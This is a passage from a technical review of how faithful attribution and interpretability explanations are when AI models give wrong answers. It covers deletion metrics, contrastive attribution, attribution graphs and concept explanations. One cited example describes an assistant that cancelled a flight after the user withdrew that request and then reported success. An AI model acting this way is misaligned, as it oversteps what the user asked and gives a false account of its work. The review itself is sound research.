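| Answer | Order of patches | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion, random order | Deletion, best and worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: A and B contribute half each | A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
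| Wrong: A and B contribute half each | A, C, B, D | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Wrong: either A or B is enough | A, B, C, D | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.71 | 0.375 and 0.875 |

The wrong answers have the same deletion score, though only one of them has a bad ranking. Comparing each with a random order tells them apart. The bad ranking beats random by 0.125, while the perfect ranking of overlapping patches beats it by 0.33. Scaling by the best and worst possible scores also works:

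scaled score = (worst − actual) ÷ (worst − best)

This gives 0.75 for the bad ranking and 1 for both perfect ones.

Yuan and colleagues did not test a random ranking, but ReAGent came close to one. A random order should get about the same area for deletion and insertion, since the model sees a random selection of patches in both cases. ReAGent's two areas were only 0.04 to 0.06 apart in the image-only test, and forcing the curves in one direction would produce some of that difference anyway. When the model answered wrongly, both areas were higher on all three benchmarks, deletion by 0.018 to 0.052 and insertion by 0.026 to 0.042. Overlapping evidence would raise both areas in this way, so bad rankings probably don't explain the whole gap.

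But overlap doesn't seem to explain all of it. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) consider combining the two measures by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which cancels out any upward shift that affects both curves equally. In the example above, the difference is 0.50 for both perfect rankings and 0.25 for the bad one.

For VTRACE, the difference fell from 0.259 for right answers to 0.217 for wrong ones on MMStar, from 0.366 to 0.282 on MathVista, and from 0.307 to 0.213 on MMMU. The difference was lower for wrong answers in 22 of the 24 image-only comparisons. If overlap raises both areas by the same amount, it accounts for about a third of VTRACE's deletion gap on MMStar and slightly less than half on MathVista and MMMU.

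### Scattered evidence and the best attainable score

Any remaining difference in scores may still not come from the ranking. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple models that each add up four weighted inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The true contributions are known, so the attributions can be perfect. Yet comprehensiveness (higher is better), averaged over all four removal steps, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input.

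Real models differ in the same way. On short restaurant and shop reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one text classifier and 0.8 for another. It also varied between inputs to the same model. They therefore scale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach for that model and input.

If wrong answers rest on more scattered patches, as the larger pixel sets in Kelly and colleagues' study suggest, even a perfect ranking will get worse deletion and insertion scores on errors, which looks just like a loss of faithfulness. Comparison with a random ranking can't reveal this effect. With four patches, a random order has a deletion area of 0.5 whether one patch carries all the evidence or all four share it equally, but the best possible area is 0.125 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Random rankings can thus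 detect overlap, but accounting for both overlap and scatter requires the best and worst attainable scores.

Finding those limits takes a lot of computation. Trying every order is infeasible beyond a dozen or so inputs, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up an order one input at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. It needs *B* × *N*² runs of the model, where *N* is the number of inputs and *B* the number of candidates kept. With 176 patches and five candidates, that is about 155,000 runs per question, whereas scoring one random ranking takes 21. Dividing the picture into 16 larger patches would cut the search to 1,280 runs but make the explanation coarser.

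Møller and colleagues approximate the upper limit with less computation by training a second network to produce rankings with a high insertion area. This takes many runs during training but very few afterwards. However, the trained network might do worse on the unusual pictures that the model gets wrong. The estimated limit would then be too low on errors, which would hide a real gap.

Edin and colleagues found that scaling rarely changed which attribution method ranked best for a given model, so VTRACE's lead over AttnLRP is probably reliable without it. This reassurance does not extend to comparisons between right and wrong answers, because the two groups contain different inputs. A later proposal, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), adjusts scores for the amount of information that each removal is expected to destroy.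 The adjustment is designed to make attribution methods comparable with each other, so it would not by itself correct for overlap or scatter.

### Whether wrong answers use the picture less

Vision-language models in general plausibly have overlapping evidence for their answers. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that heavily degrading images barely lowered accuracy on common benchmarks. Models also often remained confident that an object was present after the experimenters had erased it, apparently because the rest of the scene was enough. Blurring also leaves coarse shapes and colours intact. These observations don't show that wrong answers rely on such cues more than right ones do.

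A wrong answer can also depend heavily on the picture. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of four vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, by where they arose. In one example, a model misread a picture of Mukden Palace in Shenyang as the Forbidden City and answered "Beijing". In another, a model recognized a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe, but answered that it came from the East Coast of North America because the correct fact was missing or inaccessible. Both answers depended on what was pictured. Vo and colleagues found both kinds of error in all four models.

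How a model uses the image also depends on the response format. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports that on counting tasks, models that answered directly needed the image mainly while processing the question. When they reasoned step by step, blocking access to the image during the reasoning also lowered accuracy. Yuan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, so both right and wrong responses probably drew on the image.

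Reporting how far a full blur lowers the likelihood of right and wrong responses would check this directly. The rescaling already requires the likelihood with and without the blur for every question. Fully masking the question text would give the same measure for text, and might explain why the joint results point the other way. If wrong responses depend more on a few words in the question, such as an answer option, removing those words early would produce the better joint scores that most methods got on errors.

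### Blurred pictures and missing words

All of these tests assume that a model's reaction to an altered input is evidence of how it handled the original. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question this assumption in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain an output, an experimenter replaces the word with a mask token, which the classifier never saw in training. Its reaction to the mask depends largely on its random starting values and other training choices, and that reaction affects the explanation of every word.

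To reduce the problem, Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on both intact inputs and inputs with most of the words removed. Accuracy on intact inputs fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on stripped inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points. When they searched for good explanations by trying random ones and keeping the best, comprehensiveness scores were up to 24 points lower for the models trained on both kinds of input. The ordinary models' high scores had partly reflected how they responded to unfamiliar inputs.

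Retraining is a poor solution for studying errors, because a retrained Qwen3-VL would be a different model with different mistakes. Repeating the split with other kinds of replacement, such as filling a patch with its average colour, would be more useful, as it would show whether the gap remains. This check matters most for the joint results, because questions in which padding tokens replace half the words are rare outside such experiments, whereas blurred patches occur in ordinary photographs.

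Blurring also affects some pictures more than others. It can erase the numbers on a diagram but leave a dog recognizable. Yuan and colleagues computed the gaps within each benchmark, but MMMU alone includes charts, chemical structures and medical images. The mixing problem from the record-matching study could therefore recur there. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers within each type of picture.

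### A small error in a long response

Even a clean comparison would concern the whole response, and the error may be a tiny part of it. In a 200-token response, for example, the model might give the only wrong token a probability of 0.9. If blurring the patch that caused the mistake lowers that probability to 0.1 and leaves the other 199 unchanged, the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls by only about 1%. An attribution could therefore miss this patch and still get a good score by finding the patches behind the 199 correct tokens. VTRACE can also take a single token as its target, but Yuan and colleagues used complete responses when they split the results by correctness, so the split can't show whether the methods found what caused the mistakes.

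## Tracing wrong tokens and hallucinations back through the model

Some researchers explain only the token or phrase where a response goes wrong, so that they don't miss a small mistake in a long one. They trace the error's causes back through the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, or the model's internal parts.

### Why this answer, and why not the right one

Someone who sees a husky labelled "wolf" can ask why the classifier answered "wolf", or why it answered "wolf" instead of "husky". Classifiers and language models give every possible output a raw score, called a logit, and then convert the logits to probabilities. Suppose the logits for the husky are 6 for "wolf" and 4 for "husky", and an attribution method divides them up like this:

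| Part of the picture | Contribution to "wolf" | Contribution to "husky" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-shaped body | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Snow | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Curled tail | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The body and the snow contribute equally to "wolf", so an answer to the first question would name both. But the body contributes just as much to "husky", so it can't be the reason the classifier preferred the wrong answer. Contrastive attribution answers the second question by dividing up the last column:

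logit difference = logit of the wrong output − logit of the right output

A difference of 2 means the classifier gives "wolf" about 7.4 times the probability of "husky" (*e*² ≈ 7.4). The snow accounts for all of that difference, and the tail slightly reduces it.

We need to know the right answer to ask the contrastive question of why a model chose a wrong answer instead. This doesn't break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels, because the gold label only determines what to explain. Whether the snow made the classifier favour "wolf" over "husky" still depends on the classifier, not on the label.

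### Contrastive attribution on four benchmarks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to mistakes two small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks. The researchers first looked for the earliest wrong token in each failed response. Four language models each proposed one, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed.

Tan and colleagues then looked for a contrast token to compare with the wrong token. They searched the model's ten most likely tokens at that position, then those of a larger Qwen3 model, and chose a token by hand if both searches failed. Replacing the wrong token with the contrast token had to bring the response back to a correct path. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

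AttnLRP, which passes credit back through the network layer by layer, then divided the logit difference among the tokens of the prompt and the response so far. A token with a positive score pushed the model towards the mistake, and one with a negative score pushed it towards the alternative. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B was asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas. It wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have been fine. The word "commas" in the prompt got no negative score, so the ban had not counted against the comma. The same word got a clearly negative score in the larger Qwen3-4B.

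Most failures never reached this stage:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Qualified | No valid contrast token | Attribution informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% | 18 of 21 |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 68% | no count given |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% | 5 of 16 |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% | 24 of 34 |

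The counts in the last column come from checks of how often two annotators agreed. They are rough, partly because they don't match the percentages (20.8% of 265 is 55, not 21). On EvalPlus, another 43.3% of failures were excluded because the first wrong token could not be identified.

The failures that qualified were near misses, because changing one token was enough to fix the response. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge, or that makes many small errors, will rarely fail this way. The excluded failures may also be harder to explain, so the last column probably overstates how often contrastive attribution would help with an ordinary failure. Multiplying the two shares shows that Tan and colleagues obtained an informative attribution for roughly 18% of all failures on IFEval, 14% on EvalPlus and 13% on MATH. The share that can be explained could be higher, because they did not try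 to explain the excluded failures.

Tan and colleagues suggest a looser test might work. For 12 failures they tried three other pairs of tokens, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. But these failures already had a valid contrast token, so the check provides little evidence about failures that have none.

### Informative does not mean faithful

Tan and colleagues counted an attribution as informative if they could see from it why the model had gone wrong. This criterion is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because the annotators knew the right answer and had an idea of which words should have mattered. They also found the judgement difficult. Before discussing their definitions, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval, 50% of the MATH and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

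An attribution can be faithful but uninformative. In one MATH problem, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue from (1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4 and wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. A heatmap over the prompt might correctly show that the model used 1.0175 and 20, but not how the calculation failed. Tan and colleagues think explaining such errors requires analyzing individual neurons. The low count on MATH therefore doesn't mean that the attributions were wrong.

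A masking test gives better evidence of faithfulness. For 60 failures from the four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. With AttnLRP, this worked in all 60 cases and took 1.7 tokens on average. A simpler method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, worked in 96.7% of cases and took 3.7 tokens. AttnLRP had evidently found tokens on which the mistakes depended, even though the benchmarks' average prompt lengths ranged from 54 to about 12,000 tokens.

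However, Tan and colleagues did not mask random tokens for comparison, and they did not run the test on correct outputs. Masking 1.7 tokens might also be enough to change a correct token, or it might take five. If it took five, that might only be because the model was more confident when it was right. The test shows that attributions of errors can be good, but not whether they are better or worse than attributions of correct outputs.

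Tan and colleagues compared wrong and right choices across models of different sizes. They ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of the 0.6B model and found that the larger models usually preferred the right token. In those cases, the scores of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all became negative, which they take as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But mostly negative scores are unsurprising, because they are meant to explain the logit difference, which is itself negative once a model prefers the right token. AttnLRP does not, however, force the scores to add up to that difference. The change in the instruction's score, from not negative in the smallest model to clearly negative in the larger ones, is more informative.

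### Where a false statement came from

A mistake in a conversation can start many turns before it appears. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) presents a tool that traces such mistakes backward. It starts with a phrase in a model's response and uses an ordinary attribution method to select up to three earlier turns that most influenced the phrase. If the model wrote one of those turns, the tool repeats the step from there. It stops at text from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches the result of a tool call, it moves to the turn where the model made that call.

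In one example from Tang and colleagues, a user asked an assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrected the request to the hotel only. The assistant cancelled the flight anyway and reported success. The mistake came from the first request, and the correction contained the evidence for the right action. They scored separately how well a method identifies each kind of source, using F1 (higher is better). The table gives the results when the tool used the model's average attention weights, first in a single step and then repeatedly.

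| Phrase explained | What the trace should find | Single step | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False phrase | source of the false phrase | 0.155 | 0.657 |
| False phrase | evidence for the right answer | 0.296 | 0.281 |
| Phrase after correction by hand | evidence for the right answer | 0.903 | 0.903 |

Repeated tracing made it much easier to find where a false phrase came from, but did not help find the evidence for the right answer. For the last row, Tang and colleagues replaced 19 wrong values with the correct ones and traced those instead, and the same method then found the evidence easily. The evidence was already in the conversation, but it had little connection to the false phrase.

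The score of 0.281 is therefore not a failure of faithfulness. If a model ignored the user's correction, a faithful answer to "why this?" should leave the correction out. Only a comparison with the right answer shows that something was missing, just as only someone who knows about the ban would notice that the word "commas" had no influence. A person who wants to fix the mistake needs both the explanation and the comparison.

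The scores of 0.657 and 0.903 concern different phrases and different kinds of source, so the difference between them is not a correctness gap either. Other language models read each conversation and judged where each phrase had come from, and these judgments served as the true sources. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with these judgments, not with the model's internal causes. Some false phrases have no source in the conversation because the model made them up.

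*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) scored the "faithfulness" of explanations for a model's answers to ambiguous prompts. A typical prompt mentions a river and then a bank, and the model may wrongly treat the bank as a financial one. A second language model judged each explanation after seeing the prompt, the answer and the gold label. It gave a higher score if the explanation named the cue that should have settled the meaning and correctly described how that cue had influenced the model. The paper's own method averaged 0.71, against 0.25 for LIME. But the judge could not see inside the model. When the model is wrong, "river" may have had almost no influence on it, and the judge can still reward an explanation for naming "river" because it points to the right answer. The averages also combine right and wrong answers.

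### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph shows some of the steps between the prompt and the answer, which attributions over the prompt leave out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons that processes the information at each token separately. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues get around this as follows:

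1. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks. It has up to 30 million units, called features, and the training penalizes it for using many of them at once. About a hundred are active at each token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the neuron blocks and leave the attention layers as they are. The result is the replacement model. Its best version for a small 18-layer language model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases.
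3. For the one prompt they want to explain, they measure the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's copy, and add it back as an "error node". They also hold fixed where the attention layers look. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. The contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.
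5. They remove the weakest parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%.

A standard example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model first retrieves Texas and then Austin. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and the "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3 to that feature's input. If an error node contributes another 1, the total input is 6, and a sixth of it is unexplained.

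An error node represents the part of the model's computation that the transcoder failed to capture. It affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so tracing stops there. The graph also doesn't show why the attention layers moved information from one token to another, because step 3 holds the attention patterns fixed. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds some of the missing attention steps.

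Step 3 adds the errors back, so the local replacement model reproduces every output of the original, including its mistakes. Matching outputs are therefore not evidence that the graph is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues test faithfulness by changing a feature inside the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

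People also have to decide what each feature means, and because they usually know whether the answer was right, they may read an ambiguous feature as a likely cause of an error. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write and score the descriptions instead. In the Dallas example, these descriptions were better than human labels at predicting which outputs a group of features would promote, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65 for the human labels. They were about as good as human labels at predicting which inputs activate the features.

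### Known entities and hallucination

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study several cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including hallucination. By default, some features push the model to decline a question because it lacks the information. When the prompt contains a name the model recognizes, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default, so the model answers. On this account, a hallucination can occur when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact needed to answer.

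*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes how Anthropic tested the account by intervening in the model. Claude normally declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude repeatedly claimed that Batkin played chess.

Ferrando et al. (2024) had found something similar in another model, Gemma 2. They identified directions in the model's internal state that track whether it recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Pushing the state along these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Since two different methods gave similar results in two models, recognition probably does help determine whether a model answers.

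The researchers induced these errors on purpose, so they knew the cause in advance. Their experiments are good evidence that the mechanism can cause hallucinations, but do not show how many ordinary hallucinations come from it, or how accurately a graph would describe one they had not induced.

The account also explains only why the model answers at all, not why it gives a particular wrong answer. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Gemma confidently answered "Dubai" instead of "Paris" when asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, yet steering the recognition features still worked. Gemma recognized the tower whether or not it had the location right. An explanation of "Dubai" that mentions only recognition would be true, but it would apply equally well to "Paris".

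### Graphs of right and wrong answers

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs for correct and incorrect answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. Guo and colleagues used three datasets of questions that require facts from several passages. For each dataset, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by LLaMA-3 8B, as judged by another language model. They merged the features at each token so that the graphs showed how tokens influenced one another.

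They then calculated six measures of each graph's shape. Three of them are easy to describe:

- Depth is the number of steps in the longest path through the graph.
- Density is the number of connections divided by the number possible. A graph with 10 tokens and 18 connections has a density of 18 ÷ (10 × 9) = 0.2.
- Concentration is the importance of the most central token, calculated with PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages.

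On all three datasets, the graphs of correct answers were deeper, denser and less concentrated than those of incorrect answers. Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, where the model tends to combine information from different tokens. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell correct from incorrect answers by their graphs. It was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking LLaMA whether its answer was right.

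They call this classifier a detector of "unfaithful" predictions, but its labels record only whether an answer is correct, not whether the graph explains the model faithfully. A wrong answer may have a shallow graph because the model took a shortcut. The husky classifier, for example, went straight from snow to "wolf", so a shallow graph showing only that step would be faithful, and a deeper, more elaborate one would be less accurate.

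The shallow graphs could also be partly an artefact of the transcoders. Suppose a model reasons from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but the transcoder fails to capture the "Texas" step. The graph then attributes that step's effect to an error node, which can't be traced back any further. It may still show a weak direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the longest path shrinks from two steps to one. If transcoders capture less of the model's computation on unusual inputs, and models make more mistakes on those inputs, graphs of wrong answers would look shallower and more fragmented even if the model reasoned just as deeply.

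The type of transcoder can have a similar effect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose features can write to several layers at once, like those of Ameisen and colleagues. In a small artificial model whose workings were known, such transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step connections. The output stayed the same, but the graph no longer showed how the model had computed it. The depth of a graph therefore may not match the depth of the model's reasoning. This would distort graphs of right and wrong answers alike, so it would create a difference between them only if it happened more often for one group.

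Difficulty may matter too, as in the record-matching study. Questions that require more facts are harder and may produce different graphs whether or not the model answers correctly. The length of the written reasoning can also change the result, because density depends on the number of tokens. Guo and colleagues balanced the number of right and wrong answers but not their difficulty or length.

They also changed the model's attention. In the early layers, they strengthened the connections among the question's words by half and halved the attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. On 667 questions with a mix of helpful and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This suggests that too little attention to the question contributed to some of the mistakes. But they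 made the same change for every question, so the experiment did not test whether the graph of any particular mistake was accurate.

### Errors left out of the tests

Two measurements would give better evidence on whether graphs are less faithful when the model is wrong. One is the unexplained share, the part of the influence on the output that comes from error nodes. The other is how often an intervention has the effect that the graph predicts. Guo and colleagues' six measures include neither, so their comparison does not answer the question.

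The replacement model's 50% match rate doesn't show how often it would reproduce the original model's mistakes, because Ameisen and colleagues calculated it only on tokens that the original model had predicted correctly. They also excluded predictions made with more than 80% confidence, which they considered too easy to be interesting. The match rate might be lower on mistakes, since the transcoder was trained on less text of rare kinds. It might also be about the same on common mistakes that the original model makes for simple reasons.

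Leaving out errors makes sense when studying how a model performs a task, because a failed attempt may not involve the relevant mechanism. The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is also a success, in which the model completes the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Tan and colleagues built graphs only for failures. In 23 of them, they found that attention to the context peaked in the middle layers and that the influence of the first token, which carries no content, grew toward the end. They link the late growth to mistakes, but correct answers might show the same pattern. Comparing studies of successes with studies of failures can't establish a correctness gap, since the models, prompts and methods all differ.

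The missing comparison no longer requires access to a company's private models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several public versions of the method, including a library that works with small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Researchers could build graphs for right and wrong answers to equally hard questions and report the unexplained share for each group. If the unexplained share were 20% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones, the correctness gap would be −0.15, meaning that the graphs missed more of the model's computation when it was wrong. Interventions on the same graphs would show whether the parts they did capture were accurate.

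## Concept-based explanations of misclassified images

Concept-based methods explain a classifier's output using concepts people recognize. If a classifier mistakes a zebra for a dog, "faint stripes" is a more useful explanation than a heatmap or a list of internal features. Hardly any studies have separately measured how faithful these explanations are when the classifier is wrong, so most of the evidence comes from tests with planted errors, attempts to correct mistakes, and one set of scores on misclassified images.

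### Scoring a whole class

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, the method on which much later work builds. For the concept "stripes" it works like this:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and some random photographs, and run both sets through the classifier.
2. Record the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network computes for each photograph.
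3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped set, is the concept direction.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how steeply the logit for "zebra" rises as the activations move in that direction.

TCAV score = zebra pictures with a positive slope ÷ all zebra pictures

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

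A class score gives little information about any single error. The score for "zebra" covers every picture with the gold label "zebra", whatever the classifier called it. Suppose the classifier gets 90 of 100 such pictures right and the score for stripes is 0.90, meaning that the slope is positive for 90 pictures. Those could be all the correctly classified pictures and none of the errors, or all ten errors and 80 of the correctly classified pictures. The slope also concerns the logit for "zebra", not the logit for the wrong answer.

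Kim and colleagues tried to explain why a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often graded level 1 as level 2. Aneurysms, which are more typical of level 2, had a fairly high score for level 1, and a doctor wanted the model to give them less weight for that level. But the score shows only that more aneurysms raise the level 1 logit. Aneurysms explain the answer "level 2" only if they raise the level 2 logit by more than the level 1 logit, so this error needs a contrastive explanation.

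A concept's direction also depends on the example pictures used to learn it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned directions for 32 concepts from each of two photograph collections. The two directions for the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, although each could be used to recognize the concept well within its own collection. Two analysts using different collections could therefore explain the same mistake differently without either having made an error.

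### A colour that the classifier ignores

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested TCAV on a classifier, knowing what its predictions were based on. The classifier labelled images of red or green bars as vertical or horizontal. Colour was unrelated to orientation, and the classifier got every test image right, but TCAV still marked colour as significant in two of the three layers.

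The network encodes colour even though its answer doesn't depend on it. TCAV counts the pictures with a positive slope and ignores the slope's size, so a slope of 0.001 on every picture gives the same score as a slope of 10. If the classifier had misclassified a bar, TCAV could have wrongly attributed the error to colour.

Schrouff and colleagues' alternative works on single pictures and takes the size of a concept's effect into account. It measures how much of the change in predicted probability, compared with an uninformative picture such as a black one, comes from the concept. By this measure, colour scored close to 0 and orientation scored about plus or minus 50 percentage points.

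The faithfulness comparison between the two methods used only pictures that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so that model errors would not be confused with explanation errors. The user study also included misclassified pictures. Participants guessed whether a classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Those who saw explanations for the individual pictures predicted 84% of the classifier's correct outputs, against 66% for those who saw no explanations. For wrong outputs, the figures were 74% and 68%, and the difference was not statistically significant. There were only 11 wrong outputs, so the study can't establish that the explanations help less on errors.

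### Correcting the zebra

Conceptual counterfactual explanations start from a single mistake by a model. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) illustrates the method with a zebra that a classifier labels as an African hunting dog.

They first build a concept bank. It has 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow and blurriness, and they learn a direction for each from 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without. (They dropped two concepts that the network could not recognize well enough.) The method then adds a weighted mixture of these directions to the zebra's feature vector and searches for the weights with the lowest total cost:

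cost = error on the label "zebra" + 0.1 × sum of the weights' sizes + 0.01 × length of the weight vector

The first term pushes the prediction towards "zebra", and the other two keep the change small and limited to a few concepts. The search cannot add a concept that the picture already contains, remove one that it lacks, or go beyond the strongest example in the concept pictures.

Suppose the logit for "zebra" is 2 below the logit for "hunting dog". Adding one unit of stripes would raise the zebra logit by 5 relative to the hunting dog logit, and adding one unit of grass would raise it by 1. Half a unit of stripes is therefore enough to correct the prediction, while a full unit of grass is not, so stripes get a large positive weight. A concept such as "dogness" can get a negative weight, which means that removing it would help correct the prediction. The explanation is that the classifier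 would have predicted "zebra" if the stripes had been clearer or the animal less dog-like.

To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers on five kinds of animal and planted one false association in each. In one, every dog in the training pictures was in snow. They collected 50 misclassified pictures of dogs without snow and checked whether "snow" was among the top three concepts.

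| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% |
| Same idea, one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Three random concepts | 2% |
| Conceptual counterfactuals, classifier with no planted association | 4% |

The method also worked in most cases when only about a fifth of the training pictures had the association. When the bank lacked "bed", the top concepts for dogs the classifier had only seen on beds included "sofa" and "bedclothes".

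### What a correction proves

Adding a concept can correct a misclassification even if the concept's absence didn't cause it. The correction shows that the concept was enough to change the output, but adding it may have compensated for a different cause.

In one of Abid and colleagues' scenarios, all the elephants in training stood near buildings. The classifier got 18% of elephants wrong when there was a building and 28% when there wasn't. If the two groups of pictures were otherwise alike, the missing building accounts for only about 36% of the errors in pictures without one. Yet the method gave buildings as an explanation for every error. For dogs, the error rates were 24% with snow and 88% without it, so the missing snow could account for about 73% of the errors in pictures without snow. These error rates are rough because each comes from only 50 pictures.

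The classifier with no planted association raises a similar problem. Its 4% is given as an average, although the separate results average 7%, and for birds the method named water in 66% of errors. This classifier may have learned that birds are often near water, or adding water may make almost any picture look more like a bird to it, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Corrections are also easy to find when a method can adjust many concepts. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) corrected 99.8% of a deepfake detector's mistakes by adding or removing some of 16 concepts. They take this as strong evidence that the concepts drive the detector's outputs. But the detector has only two possible outputs, "real" and "fake", so adjusting 16 random directions might correct nearly as many mistakes.

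Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, compared suppressing relevant concepts with suppressing random ones. They used a language model that passes its computation through 33,732 medical concepts, and asked it to spot urgent cases in descriptions of patients. It detected 47 and missed 85. Suppressing the 20 concepts most associated with the type of hazard corrected 17 of the misses, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each change also turned more than half of the correct detections into misses. The corrections therefore probably came from disturbing the model, not from repairing the cause of its mistakes.

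A better test would change the picture itself. If the missing snow caused the mistake, putting the same dog in snow should correct it more often than putting the dog against an unrelated background.

### Scores on misclassified images

Yamauchi and colleagues, whose method explained the brambling by its "orange mottled plumage", scored explanations on 100 misclassified images per classifier and on 1,000 test images, without separating right from wrong outputs in the second set. The score is the slope of the predicted class's logit in the direction of the chosen phrase. A higher score is better. The table compares the method's top phrase with a random phrase from the same list.

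| Classifier | Top phrase, mixed → wrong | Random phrase, mixed → wrong | Lead over random, mixed → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.161 → 0.227 | −0.088 → −0.041 | 0.249 → 0.268 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.060 → 0.083 | −0.041 → −0.027 | 0.101 → 0.110 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 1.425 → 1.934 | −0.598 → −0.286 | 2.023 → 2.220 |
| ViT | 0.138 → 0.148 | −0.014 → −0.016 | 0.152 → 0.164 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.047 → 0.052 | −0.027 → −0.022 | 0.074 → 0.074 |

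For all five classifiers, the explanations scored higher on misclassified images than on a mix of correctly and incorrectly classified ones. But random phrases also scored higher for four of the classifiers, so the explanations' lead over random phrases grew by at most 10%. A comparison with correctly classified images alone would probably show a slightly larger difference.

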